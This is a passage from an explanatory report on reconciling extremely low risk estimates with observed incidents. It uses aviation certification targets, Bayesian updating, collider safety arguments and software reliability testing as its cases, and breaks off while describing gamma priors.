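# Weighing Low Risk Estimates Against Observed Incidents

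## What a failure rate says and what an incident adds

Engineers and regulators estimate how often dangerous equipment will fail. They estimate some failures to be so rare that nobody expects to see one, but occasionally one happens. Whoever has to respond must then weigh the failure against the analysis that found it almost impossible. This problem arises in aviation, nuclear power, medicine and spaceflight, and more recently in artificial intelligence, where developers publish both estimates of how often their systems misbehave and reports of misbehaviour. In this report, an incident is an observed event that had been estimated to be very rare, whether or not it did harm. A near miss is an incident that did no serious harm but could have.

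In a hypothetical case, a manufacturer calculates that all the cockpit displays in its new airliner will go dark in cloud no more than once in a billion flight hours. After the fleet has flown 100,000 hours, a crew reports this failure. They landed safely, so it was a near miss. If the calculation is right, the chance of such a failure so early was at most about one in 10,000. It may have been bad luck. The report may also be mistaken, if the displays only dimmed or one stayed lit. Or the manufacturer may have underestimated the rate, in which case another failure could happen soon.

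### Rate, exposure and expected number

A failure rate is the expected number of failures of a stated kind per unit of use. For aircraft, the usual unit is the flight hour. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, uses an "average probability per flight hour". *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the FAA's current guidance to manufacturers, defines this as the predicted number of failures over the operating lives of all aircraft of the type, divided by the total hours those aircraft will fly. In practice, analysts usually divide the probability of the failure on a typical flight by the length of the flight, so four in a billion on a four-hour flight becomes one in a billion per hour.

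Exposure is the amount of use over which failures could have occurred. Twenty aircraft that have each flown 5,000 hours have an exposure of 100,000 hours. Multiplying rate by exposure gives the expected number of failures, which for the dark displays is

10⁻⁹ per hour × 10⁵ hours = 10⁻⁴, or one in 10,000.

When the expected number of failures is this small, it nearly equals the probability of at least one failure. For larger values the two differ. If failures arrive at a steady rate, the probability of at least one is 1 − e⁻ⁿ, where n is the expected number, so an expected number of 1 still leaves a 37% chance of none. MathPages, a website of mathematical notes, uses 10 million flight hours as a benchmark. A system that fails once in a billion hours has a one in 100 chance of failing in that time.

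A steady rate also means that the early hours are no safer than the later ones. Masson (2025), in *How Much Do Low Probabilities Protect Me?*, gives the example of a light bulb with a mean time between failures of 5,000 hours that blows the first time someone switches it on. At a steady rate, about one such bulb in every 5,000 will fail in its first hour. Masson concludes that small probabilities give no absolute protection. That is right as far as luck goes, but someone whose bulb fails that early might also suspect a manufacturing problem.

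### Prior, likelihood ratio and posterior

Suppose the buyer knows that one bulb in 1,000 comes from a faulty batch, and that half of the faulty bulbs blow within an hour. The prior is the probability one gives to a hypothesis before taking a piece of evidence into account. Here it is one in 1,000 that this bulb is faulty. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. A faulty bulb blows in its first hour with probability 1/2 and a sound one with probability 1/5,000, so the ratio is 2,500. The posterior is the probability of the hypothesis once the evidence is in, and the easiest way to reach it is to write the prior as odds and multiply:

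prior odds of 1 to 999, times 2,500, give posterior odds of 2,500 to 999, or about 71%.

So the bulb was probably faulty, even though faulty bulbs are rare. If the factory lets through only one faulty bulb in 100,000, the same multiplication gives about a 2.4% chance that the bulb was faulty, and bad luck is a much more likely explanation.

Likewise, one in 10,000 is the probability of the display incident if the manufacturer's rate is correct, not the probability that the rate is correct. To get the second probability from the first, we also have to ask how probable the incident would be under a rival account of the displays, and how plausible that account was beforehand.

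A failure rate involves two kinds of uncertainty, and a single number may not show which one applies. Even someone who knew the true rate exactly could not say when the next failure would come. Statisticians call this uncertainty about chance outcomes aleatory. Uncertainty about the true rate itself is epistemic, and evidence can reduce it.

Two engineers can both estimate the display failure rate at one in a billion per hour and still respond differently to a failure. Anna is certain that the rate is exactly that. Ben thinks the design is almost certainly perfect, with a rate of zero, but he allows a one in 10,000 chance that a software flaw makes the displays fail once every 100,000 hours. His average is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁹, so before the first flight he and Anna expect the same number of failures in the first hour. If the displays then fail, Anna's estimate doesn't change, because she was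 already certain of the rate. Ben now knows that the flaw exists, and his estimate rises ten-thousandfold. A certificate that lists only "10⁻⁹" doesn't show which of these beliefs is behind the figure. Anna's certainty is never justified for real equipment, because the analysis could always be wrong.

### How aircraft certification arrived at one in a billion

Early airworthiness codes specified what designers had to build. Vincent (2021), in *Understanding ‘one in a billion’ in aircraft system safety assessments*, quotes a rule that required guards on chain sprockets to keep the chain from jamming. Automatic landing systems, which arrived in the early 1960s, had too many interdependent parts for such rules, so regulators began to specify a level of safety and leave designers to show that their systems met it.

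The number itself goes back to Concorde. As the FAA tells the history, British regulators in the 1960s put the probability of a severe accident at about one per million flight hours. They estimated roughly that a tenth of those accidents came from the design of aircraft systems, as opposed to other causes, and concluded that such accidents should happen less than once in 10 million hours. Proving this for a whole aircraft meant adding up every hazard on it, which they found onerous and somewhat impractical. So they assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred failure conditions that could be catastrophic, and gave each an equal share:

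10⁻⁶ × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

*CS-25 Amendment 24*, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) 2020 revision of its rules for large aeroplanes, repeats the derivation and describes the figure of one hundred as an arbitrary assumption. *System Design and Analysis*, from Europe's earlier Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA), also calls it arbitrary and explains that without it, nobody can tell whether an aircraft meets the overall target until someone has analysed all of its systems together. The assumption lets a regulator judge one system at a time. But an aircraft with 300 such conditions, each exactly at its limit, would pass every individual test and still miss the overall target by a factor of three.

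Vincent starts from a different accident record, roughly four accidents per million hours in the 1970s. In that account, the systems accounted for about four accidents per 10 million hours, so the target of one per 10 million required a fourfold improvement. In the official account, the same target only required new designs to be no worse than old ones. Both accounts arrive at 10⁻⁹, which suggests that the figure depends a good deal on round numbers and policy as well as on the accident record.

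The derivation also affects how surprising the dark displays should be. If all hundred conditions are at their limits, the chance that at least one occurs in the first 100,000 hours is about one in 100. An observer who would have been equally surprised by any of them should start from that figure rather than from one in 10,000.

Less severe failures may be more frequent. The current scale runs as follows.

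| Severity | Typical effect | Required probability | Limit per flight hour, to an order of magnitude | Expected occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, a little more work for the crew | Probable | 10⁻³ | Once or more in the life of each aircraft |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, discomfort or possible injuries | Remote | 10⁻⁵ | Several times over the lives of a number of aircraft of the type |
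| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, serious or fatal injury to a few people | Extremely remote | 10⁻⁷ | A few times in the life of the whole fleet |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 10⁻⁹ | Never in the life of the whole fleet |

The FAA and EASA agree on the limits for the three more serious classes. The 10⁻³ figure for minor failures is an FAA reference value that manufacturers don't have to show they meet, and failures with no effect on safety have no limit. In practice, "order of magnitude" means that the FAA may accept a calculated rate of up to three times the limit for a catastrophic failure.

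### What stands behind the number

A failure rate of one in a billion hours is a design target for new aircraft. No one has measured it on a new aircraft, because a thousand aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year each would need more than 300 years to accumulate a billion hours. Manufacturers support the figure by calculation, combining the failure rates of parts that fail often enough to count.

Most low risk estimates are so low because they multiply the failure probabilities of separate components. MathPages' *Probability for Regulatory Requirements* considers two independent components, each failing once per million hours, on an aircraft that makes nine-hour flights. Suppose the danger arises only if both fail. If mechanics check and repair both before every flight, the pair fails together at a rate of about 9 × 10⁻¹² per hour, far inside the limit. If failures stay hidden and mechanics check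 only every 1,000 flights, the rate is about 9 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, well outside it. This thousandfold difference comes entirely from the assumption about maintenance. The estimate depends even more on the assumption of independence, because a single cause that disabled both components would make the multiplication meaningless.

Regulators know this and limit their reliance on calculated probabilities. The FAA warns that an analysis is only as accurate as its assumptions, data and techniques, and it does not allow any single failure to be catastrophic, whatever its probability. EASA does not normally accept certain combinations of failures, such as the failure of two hydraulic systems, as extremely improbable, whatever the calculated probability. The FAA also says that its probability values are not accident-rate goals, and that a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ is insufficient if relevant experience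 indicates that the failure can occur. Under that guidance, the airliner's manufacturer could not answer the crew's report simply by repeating the calculation.

There is still a reasonable case for the method. The FAA has kept the Concorde values because it judges that aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service. That record is good evidence for the combination of redundancy, engineering judgement and arithmetic, but much weaker evidence for any particular estimate of 10⁻⁹, since a fleet could have an excellent record even if several of its hundred estimates were badly wrong.

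Incidents lead to changes in the rules, though slowly. In *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the regulation behind the current guidance, the FAA cites past accidents and incidents as a reason for acting and attributes some of them partly to weak standards on failures that stay hidden when they occur. It also took up a recommendation from the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, to ensure that manufacturers justify the assumptions and data in their assessments of new technology. This feedback is less consistent for individual aircraft types. Vincent observed in 2021 that no systematic process checked certification assumptions throughout a type's service life, although an accident might prompt someone to reexamine them.

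### Three ways to discount an incident

Discounting an incident means giving it less weight because the estimated risk is low. The manufacturer could discount the crew's report by doubting it, by attributing the failure to chance, or by accepting that the failure happened and continuing to fly. People tend to confuse these responses, but the first concerns whether the failure happened, the second why it happened, and the third what to do about it.

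A low failure rate is a fair consideration when judging whether an incident happened as reported. If crews misreport display failures more often than displays fail, a report with no other evidence is more likely to be a mistake than a real failure. But if flight-recorder data confirm that the displays went dark, the low rate is no longer relevant to whether they did.

Suppose the recorder confirms the report and the manufacturer replies that somebody was going to be unlucky eventually. The question is now what the event shows about the failure rate. The estimate itself is in doubt, so the fact that it is low is not evidence that it is correct. The prior should depend on the reasons for trusting the analysis, such as tests of the assumption that the displays fail independently, much as it depended on the buyer's knowledge of the factory in the bulb example. If a very low estimate is poorly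 supported, an incident should raise it substantially.

Even someone who concludes that the estimate was wrong may decide to keep the fleet flying. If investigators raise the rate a hundredfold, to one failure in 10 million hours, and the fleet will fly another 100,000 hours before engineers can install a fix, the chance of a second failure in that time is one in 100. Whether that is tolerable depends on what a second failure would do, what grounding the fleet would cost and whether crews can protect themselves in the meantime. The FAA faced this kind of choice after the first Boeing 737 MAX crash in 2018. The calculation has to use the revised rate. The old rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour would give a chance of one in 10,000, but using it would mean assuming that the incident was bad luck.

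Caution can also be reasonable when a reported failure probably didn't happen. An airline that thinks the crew was probably mistaken may still keep the aircraft on the ground for a day while technicians read the recorder, because a day's delay would do much less harm than losing the displays again in worse weather.

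## What a very small estimate depends on

The manufacturer calculated that the airliner's displays would all go dark no more than once in a billion flight hours. That figure holds only if the calculation is sound, and no calculation can fully account for the chance that it is mistaken. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) raised this problem for scientific reports on possible catastrophes. If a report puts the probability of a disaster at one in a billion, the paper argues, that is the probability given that the report's argument is correct. To estimate the probability of the disaster itself, a reader also has to allow for a mistake in the report.

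The two figures need separate names. The stated estimate is the failure rate that an analysis gives on the assumption that the analysis is sound. The overall estimate is the failure rate after allowing for the chance that the analysis is wrong. Ord and colleagues connect them with a standard rule of probability. If X is "the catastrophe occurs" and A is "the argument is sound", then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not-A) × P(not-A).

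Here P(X given A) is the stated estimate and P(X) is the overall estimate. In their example the report looks very solid, so they put the chance of a serious flaw at only one in 1,000. They also assume that the disaster would be unlikely even if the argument were flawed, again one in 1,000. With a stated estimate of one in a billion, this gives

10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶.

The overall estimate is a thousand times the stated one, and almost all of it comes from the second term.

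The correction matters only when the stated estimate is very small. An estimate of 10% would barely change. A claim that a disaster is impossible sets the first term to zero but leaves the second unchanged. A mistake could also have made the estimate too high, but an estimate of one in a billion can be too high by at most one in a billion, while it can be too low by far more.

### How often arguments are wrong

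An argument can fail in its background theory, in the model that applies the theory to the case, or in the calculation. Lord Kelvin put the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years because nobody at the time knew that radioactive decay heats the planet. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric.

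To estimate how common such failures are, Ord and colleagues start from retractions. Journals had retracted about six in every 100,000 papers in a large biomedical database. Using a statistical model, Cokol and colleagues estimated that the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. For slips in simple arithmetic, the comparison is with hospitals, where staff get the dose wrong in roughly 1–2% of drug administrations, although patients' lives may depend on it. Ord and colleagues expect risk analysts to do better than that, but not by many orders of magnitude, and they consider one mistake per 1,000 simple calculations a reasonable estimate.

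None of these rates comes from safety analyses. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious flaws is probably higher than the retraction rate. But many flaws do not invalidate a paper's conclusion, and the safety analysis of a reactor or an aircraft usually gets more checking than an ordinary paper. One in 1,000 is a plausible order of magnitude for P(not-A), but nobody has measured it.

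### The collider safety reports

Ord and colleagues used particle colliders as a test case. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, some people feared that it might create a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter that could convert the Earth into more of itself. Physicists replied that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout the universe, and that the Moon and the stars have survived. An influential paper by Dar, De Rújula and colleagues used this argument to estimate the risk at less than 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year of operation.

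Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in that paper. If each step has a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%, which they say would easily overshadow the risk estimate. They are right as long as P(X given not-A), the probability of the disaster if there is an error, is above about one in 1.5 million, because multiplying it by 0.3% then gives more than the estimated 2 × 10⁻⁹.

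The cosmic-ray argument turned out to have a gap. In 2005, five years after RHIC began running, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody would be around to observe it if it had been destroyed. They corrected for this effect and concluded that the risk was below 10⁻¹² per year. Ord and colleagues cite the episode to show that an important safety argument can contain a flaw that experts miss. But the corrected limit was lower than the original, so fixing the flaw did not reveal a larger risk.

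Another worry was that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN might produce black holes. Giddings and Mangano answered with three arguments. Several physical theories imply that such black holes would decay at once. If they did not decay, they would probably keep their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced charged ones that ordinary matter could stop. If they were both stable and neutral, either they would take longer to consume the Earth than the planet will naturally last, or they would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues praise this structure because each argument covers part of the risk left if the earlier ones fail.

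Giddings and Mangano published no probability, but according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano spoke at an Oxford conference of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. A figure that small adds a negligible amount to the overall estimate, which then depends almost entirely on the chance of an error multiplied by the risk if an error exists. *These are not the probabilities you are looking for*, a post on an Oxford ethics blog, makes a similar complaint about a quoted figure of one in 50 million for strangelets at the LHC.

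Ord and colleagues calculated how small the second term, P(X given not-A) × P(not-A), would have to be for the experiment to be acceptable. Destroying the Earth would kill at least 6.5 billion people, so if society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, a figure they chose only for illustration, the term has to stay below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if only one such argument in 10,000 contains a serious error, the chance of disaster given an error must then be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume a value that low without a substantive argument, and concluded that the safety report should not be the final word. In the summary of the 2010 journal version, they go further and conclude that the risks are larger than the official estimates. That follows for the overall estimate, but it doesn't mean that the LHC was dangerous. The collider has since run for years without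 harm, but this is little evidence about which figure was right, because harm was very unlikely on any of them.

### A bound for engineers

Engineers face the same problem with less exotic systems. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, consider the risk on one flight of a newly certified aircraft type. The analysts claim that the probability of a catastrophic failure per flight is at most qL, and they are at least pL confident in the claim. If the claim is false, they are sure that the probability is no worse than qH. The chance of an accident on the next flight is then at most

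pL × qL + (1 − pL) × qH.

In their example the claim is 10⁻⁹, the confidence is 99%, and the worst case is 10⁻³:

0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵.

This is an upper bound, whereas Ord and colleagues' formula gives a best estimate, but the two have the same structure. The bound is 10,000 times the claimed figure. Changing the inputs one at a time shows how each one affects it.

| Claimed probability, qL | Confidence, pL | Worst case if the claim is false, qH | Bound |
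|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 99% | 10⁻³ | 1.0001 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻¹² | 99% | 10⁻³ | 1.0000 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 99% | 10⁻³ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 99.9% | 10⁻³ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 99% | 1 | 1.0 × 10⁻² |

Making the claim a thousand times stronger lowers the bound by only about 0.01%, because the first term was already negligible, and making it a thousand times weaker raises the bound by only 10%. Cutting the doubt from 1% to 0.1% helps much more, as does limiting the damage if the claim is wrong, for example with a backup that doesn't depend on the same analysis.

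In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) had already worked out the case in the last row, where the analysts can't rule out that the system fails every time. They wanted to check whether a common piece of informal reasoning was valid. During the licensing of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain, experts could not agree that the software of the main protection system failed less than once in 10,000 demands. Some seemed to reason that if they were reasonably confident of one in 10,000, they could treat one in 1,000 as certain. With no other evidence, this works only for someone who is at least 99.91% confident in the stronger figure. The regulators did accept one in 1,000, and later testing supported it.

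### Why testing cannot supply the confidence

At Sizewell's level, testing is practical. Bishop and colleagues calculate that if a system handles 4,602 demands without a failure, an assessor can be 99% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands. The test cases have to match real use, and the testers have to recognise every failure.

Supporting an estimate ten times smaller takes ten times as much testing. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Its average time to failure is about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take about 114 years on average to produce one failure, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

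Removing bugs during testing doesn't shorten the testing enough. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which one program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required rate after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Testers tend to find the bugs that cause frequent failures first, which leaves the ones that rarely cause any.

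In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) look back at their 1993 paper, which reached a similar conclusion. Under one standard way of representing complete ignorance about a system, a failure-free run of any length gives only an even chance of another run as long. An even chance of surviving the next billion hours would therefore require a billion hours of testing without failure.

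Faster computers have since made very large simulated tests possible. Littlewood and Strigini accept this, but point out that testers must then establish whether the simulation and the program that marks the answers are trustworthy. The lowest failure probability that anyone can justify depends on the system and the evidence, and they reject the popular reading of their work that it can never be below 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵. Butler and Finelli likewise found that 16 days of testing would be enough for a system that receives one input a month, if testers can run an input in a tenth of a second. Testers can't save time this way with flight controls, which process ten or more inputs a second.

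People draw different practical conclusions from this. Ladkin (2005) recommends giving up claims of ultra-low failure rates that nobody can demonstrate. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that quantifying software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case and helps to show that risks are as low as reasonably practicable. But he doubts that it will be practical in every case. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, point out that Western aviation regulators ask manufacturers to show that they followed high-quality development practices, rather than to give a failure probability for design faults. So the 10⁻⁹ calculated for the dark displays may leave out flaws in their software.

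### What failure-free use adds

Once a system is in service, each flight or trip without an accident is further evidence. To use this evidence, an assessor needs a prior, but few people can say how much probability they give to every possible failure rate. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only the beliefs she can defend, such as "I am 80% confident that the rate is below this figure". *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains that the method then uses whichever prior gives the worst result among all those that fit her beliefs.

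Bishop and colleagues apply this to an assessor who is 80% confident that a system fails on at most one demand in 100,000. At first she has to allow for an accident probability of about 20% on the next demand, because she has set no limit on how bad the system could be. After 1,000 accident-free demands, the bound falls to about one in 10,000, still ten times the claim. It takes about 8,500 accident-free demands to bring the bound down to twice the claim. For a claim of 10⁻⁹ and an initial confidence of 99%, reaching twice the claim takes about 3.7 million failure-free demands by the same formula. A large airline fleet can make that many flights, but with passengers aboard. The assessor also gets a result this good only because she started with 99% confidence.

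The bound never falls below the original claim, however long the good record, unless the assessor also gives some probability to the system having no faults. For simple software that its developers have partly verified by proof, that probability can be easier to defend than a claim about a tiny but non-zero failure rate, since experts are known to be poor at judging the extreme tails of a distribution.

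American drivers cause about one death per 100 million miles. An evaluator who uses no prior opinion would need to see 275 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that a type of self-driving car does at least as well. Bishop and colleagues report that 69 million would be enough for someone already 90% confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than the target. They suggest making a weaker claim, that a small fleet will probably have no accident over a limited period. If it has none, the operator can justify a longer period or a larger fleet.

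Even a method designed to be pessimistic can give optimistic answers. The most pessimistic prior for one question is not always the most pessimistic for another, so each question needs its own analysis. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) works out the worst cases for the chance of operating without failure in future. Incomplete data can also make estimates too optimistic. A car's log may show that its safety monitor made a mistake without showing whether it raised a false alarm or missed a danger. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) reports that assessors who tried to use such logs cautiously could still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

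### Independent parts and common causes

Since nobody can test for a rate of 10⁻⁹, analysts usually calculate it by multiplying larger probabilities, as in the MathPages example of two components. Butler and Finelli give a software example. Three teams separately write the same program, and the system uses the majority result, so it fails only when at least two programs are wrong on the same run. If each program is wrong once in a million runs and their errors are independent, the system fails about three times in a trillion runs. At one run per second, that is about 10⁻⁸ per hour. Without assuming independence, the hourly probability could be anything from zero to about one in 100.

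In a common-cause failure, a single event or flaw disables several components that were supposed to back each other up. Suppose two displays each have a one in 100,000 chance of failing in a given hour. If they fail independently, the chance of losing both in that hour is 10⁻¹⁰. If one in every hundred failures has a cause that disables both displays, such as a shared software bug, the chance is about 10⁻⁷, a thousand times higher, and almost all of it comes from the shared causes.

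The common cause can also be a person. In an example from the National Research Council's *Probability and Reliability Analysis* (1998), one engine of a twin-engine aircraft fails and the crew shut down the working one. Assuming independence understates the risk when an accident requires several failures together, and overstates it when any one failure is enough. The smallest estimates nearly always come from calculations that require several failures.

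For physical faults, engineers can make independence much more realistic, for instance by giving each computer its own case and power supply. Having programmers work separately is less effective. Knight and Leveson collected 27 versions of one program and ran each on a million inputs. The versions failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, and they failed together much more often than independence would predict, probably because some inputs are difficult for every programmer. The experiment shows that separately written programs can share errors. But these programs were far less reliable than flight software, so the results can't be used to estimate how often flight software would share errors.

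Testing can't provide the missing evidence either. In another of Butler and Finelli's examples, two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours, and analysts who assume independence expect joint failures at a rate of about 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. Even if the true rate is 10⁻⁷, a thousand times higher, a 100-year test will probably produce no joint failures.

A second argument for safety makes an undetected error less likely to matter, as Ord and colleagues say, but only to the extent that the two arguments have different weaknesses. For example, two teams that reach the same figure from the same faulty data have not confirmed it.

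### What a good forecasting record shows

Someone might trust a very small estimate because the people who made it have a good record. The usual measure of such a record is calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies over many forecasts. If a forecaster is perfectly calibrated, then in the long run one in ten of the events she calls 10% likely will happen, and the same holds for every other probability she uses.

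A single outcome can't show whether a probability estimate was accurate. Friedman (2025) observes in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* that a general who gives himself a 70% chance of winning a battle and loses may have judged badly or been unlucky. The standard solution is to look at many judgements together, such as all the battles that generals gave themselves a 70% chance of winning. For very small probabilities, there are never enough judgements to do this. If a forecaster gave 1,000 events a one in a million chance and none of them happened, that record would be unsurprising even if each event had a real probability of one in 1,000.

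Good calibration at 10% or 1% doesn't show that a forecaster's much smaller estimates are reliable, because a rare failure of method barely changes the results at 10% or 1%. If her method fails once in 1,000 forecasts, the event has a 50% chance of happening when it does, and her probabilities are otherwise exact, then her 10% forecasts come true 10.04% of the time and her 1% forecasts about 1.05% of the time. Detecting the difference reliably would take more than 100,000 of the 1% forecasts. But her one-in-a-million forecasts come true about once in 2,000 times, which is about 500 times as often as she estimated.

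*Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016) compared 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities in physics, medicine and other fields with the uncertainties that the researchers had reported. If those uncertainties were correct and errors followed the normal curve, two measurements of the same quantity would differ by more than their combined uncertainty 32% of the time. In particle physics they did so 41% of the time. They should have differed by more than five times that uncertainty about once in 1.75 million comparisons, but did so in 2.4% of them. In comparisons between laboratories the figure was 12%. The researchers' uncertainties were therefore a fair guide to ordinary errors, but the normal curve was not a reliable source for one-in-a-million probabilities, because it leaves out errors nobody has thought of. For example, one accelerator's measurements varied for years before physicists traced the cause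 to leakage currents from nearby electric trains.

People who feel certain are also wrong more often than they expect. According to *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein found that people who were 100% sure of their answers were right only 70 to 85% of the time. The participants were answering quiz questions, so this is weak evidence about engineers who have spent years on a safety case.

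Some very small probabilities are trustworthy. Ord and colleagues mention lotteries, which nobody could run if probabilities below one in a million were always unreliable. But one lottery ticket has to win, so if the stated probability is too low for some tickets, it must be too high for others. Estimates of the chance that a reactor or an aircraft will fail have no such constraint, so they can all be much too low.

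### Are the corrections only guesses?

The main objection is that P(not-A) and P(X given not-A) are themselves guesses, so the correction replaces a careful calculation with the product of two rough numbers. There is real disagreement about P(not-A). In *Reducing Our Ignorance*, Holloway and Johnson asked how confident one should be in a system because it satisfies a given safety standard. They expected that some respected experts would answer "None at all" and equally respected ones would answer "Beyond a reasonable doubt".

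But using the stated estimate without a correction also involves a guess, and a much bolder one. For a figure of 10⁻⁹ to stay roughly unchanged, the product of the two numbers has to be well below 10⁻⁹, as it would be if both were around one in 100,000. Values that small are harder to defend than one in 1,000. Ord and colleagues also apply the doubt to their own reasoning. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that readers should take safety reports at face value, averaging 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁶ with those weights gives about 10⁻⁷, a hundred times the stated estimate.

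*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that rough probabilities are unavoidable when a choice can't wait. It compares warnings about AI with the engineers' warnings before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, and those engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on either. This is a good reason to use the best available guesses, though it doesn't make them more accurate. Better data would help. Bishop and colleagues want companies and regulators to study how often safety claims have been wrong, and how badly. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting even the simplest figures of this kind, such as how often a property that developers had "proved" about a program turned out to be false.

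P(X given not-A) is the weaker of the two inputs. A flawed argument can have a true conclusion, as the RHIC case suggests, so finding a flaw doesn't show how likely the disaster is. A reasonable starting point is the probability one would have given the event without the argument. For the cockpit displays, that could come from the service records of earlier display systems, including how often they failed in ways their designers had ruled out. No such record exists for strangelets, and physicists who agree that the safety argument might be wrong could still differ by many orders of magnitude on how likely a disaster would be if it were.

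If any nonzero probability of disaster is enough to rule out an action, every action could be ruled out, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Philosophers call a related problem Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny probability of a sufficiently enormous loss seems to outweigh every ordinary consideration. Ord and colleagues answer that no plausible mechanism connects the pencil with the disaster, so not dropping it is just as likely to destroy the world and the two risks cancel. The dark displays are different because a shared software fault is a familiar way for several displays to fail at once, and no comparable mechanism would cause the same failure if the aircraft stayed on the ground.

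## How far one incident should move the estimate

Suppose the airliner's displays really did go dark after the fleet had flown 100,000 hours. How far the incident should raise the overall estimate depends mainly on the chance of error it already allowed for and which failure rates that allowance covered.

### Two hypotheses and one failure

The kind of prior that Bishop and colleagues updated on accident-free flights also works for a failure. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the manufacturer's claim is right and the displays fail at 10⁻⁹ per hour, and a 1% chance that it is wrong and they fail at 10⁻⁵ per hour, or once in 100,000 hours. Before the first flight, the overall estimate is

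0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 10⁻⁷ per hour.

If failures arrive at a constant rate, the probability of exactly one is n × e⁻ⁿ, where n is the expected number. After 100,000 hours, n is 0.0001 if the claim is right and 1 if it is wrong. The probability of exactly one failure is therefore about 0.0001 in the first case and 0.37 in the second, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 3,700. The prior odds that the claim was wrong were 1 to 99, so the posterior odds are

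3,700 to 99, or about 37 to 1.

The probability that the claim is wrong has risen from 1% to about 97%, and the overall estimate has risen about a hundredfold, to roughly 10⁻⁵ per hour.

Someone who had been 99.9% sure of the claim should now think it 79% likely to be wrong. Someone who had been 99.99% sure should think it only 27% likely to be wrong, so she can reasonably still believe that the analysis was probably right. But her overall estimate should rise to about 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, 2,700 times the stated estimate.

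If the displays first fail after a billion hours, the estimate stays at about 10⁻⁹ per hour, because at that rate about one failure is expected in that time. At 10⁻⁵ per hour, the displays would have failed about 10,000 times by then, so the long record had already ruled out the higher rate.

With only two hypotheses, the calculation can go wrong for failures between these extremes. Suppose the first failure comes after a million hours. At 10⁻⁵ per hour, about ten failures would be expected by then, so the probability that the claim is wrong falls to about 0.5%. But if the claim is right, there was only a one in 1,000 chance of a failure by that time. Neither hypothesis fits well, and the calculation favors the claim only because the alternative fits even worse. The manufacturer can correct this by allowing for the claim to be wrong by different amounts. If the 1% is divided equally among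 rates of 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁸, a first failure at a million hours raises the probability that the claim is wrong to about 54%, and the overall estimate to about 4 × 10⁻⁷. Dividing the doubt this way makes little difference for the failure at 100,000 hours, where the probability that the claim is wrong is 92% instead of 97%.

### A prior that leaves too little room for error

Analysts often describe their uncertainty about a failure rate with a single smooth curve. In nuclear safety work, a common choice is a gamma distribution, a flexible curve for quantities that can't be negative, with a "shape" of 0.5. It belongs to a group of priors meant to add little information beyond an average, and Kelly, Youngblood and Vedros (2010), in *Minimally Informative Prior Distributions for PSA*, call it the most commonly used of them. It is also very easy to update. For an average of 10⁻⁹ per hour,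 the estimate after k failures in t hours is

(0.5 + k) ÷ (5 × 10⁸ + t).

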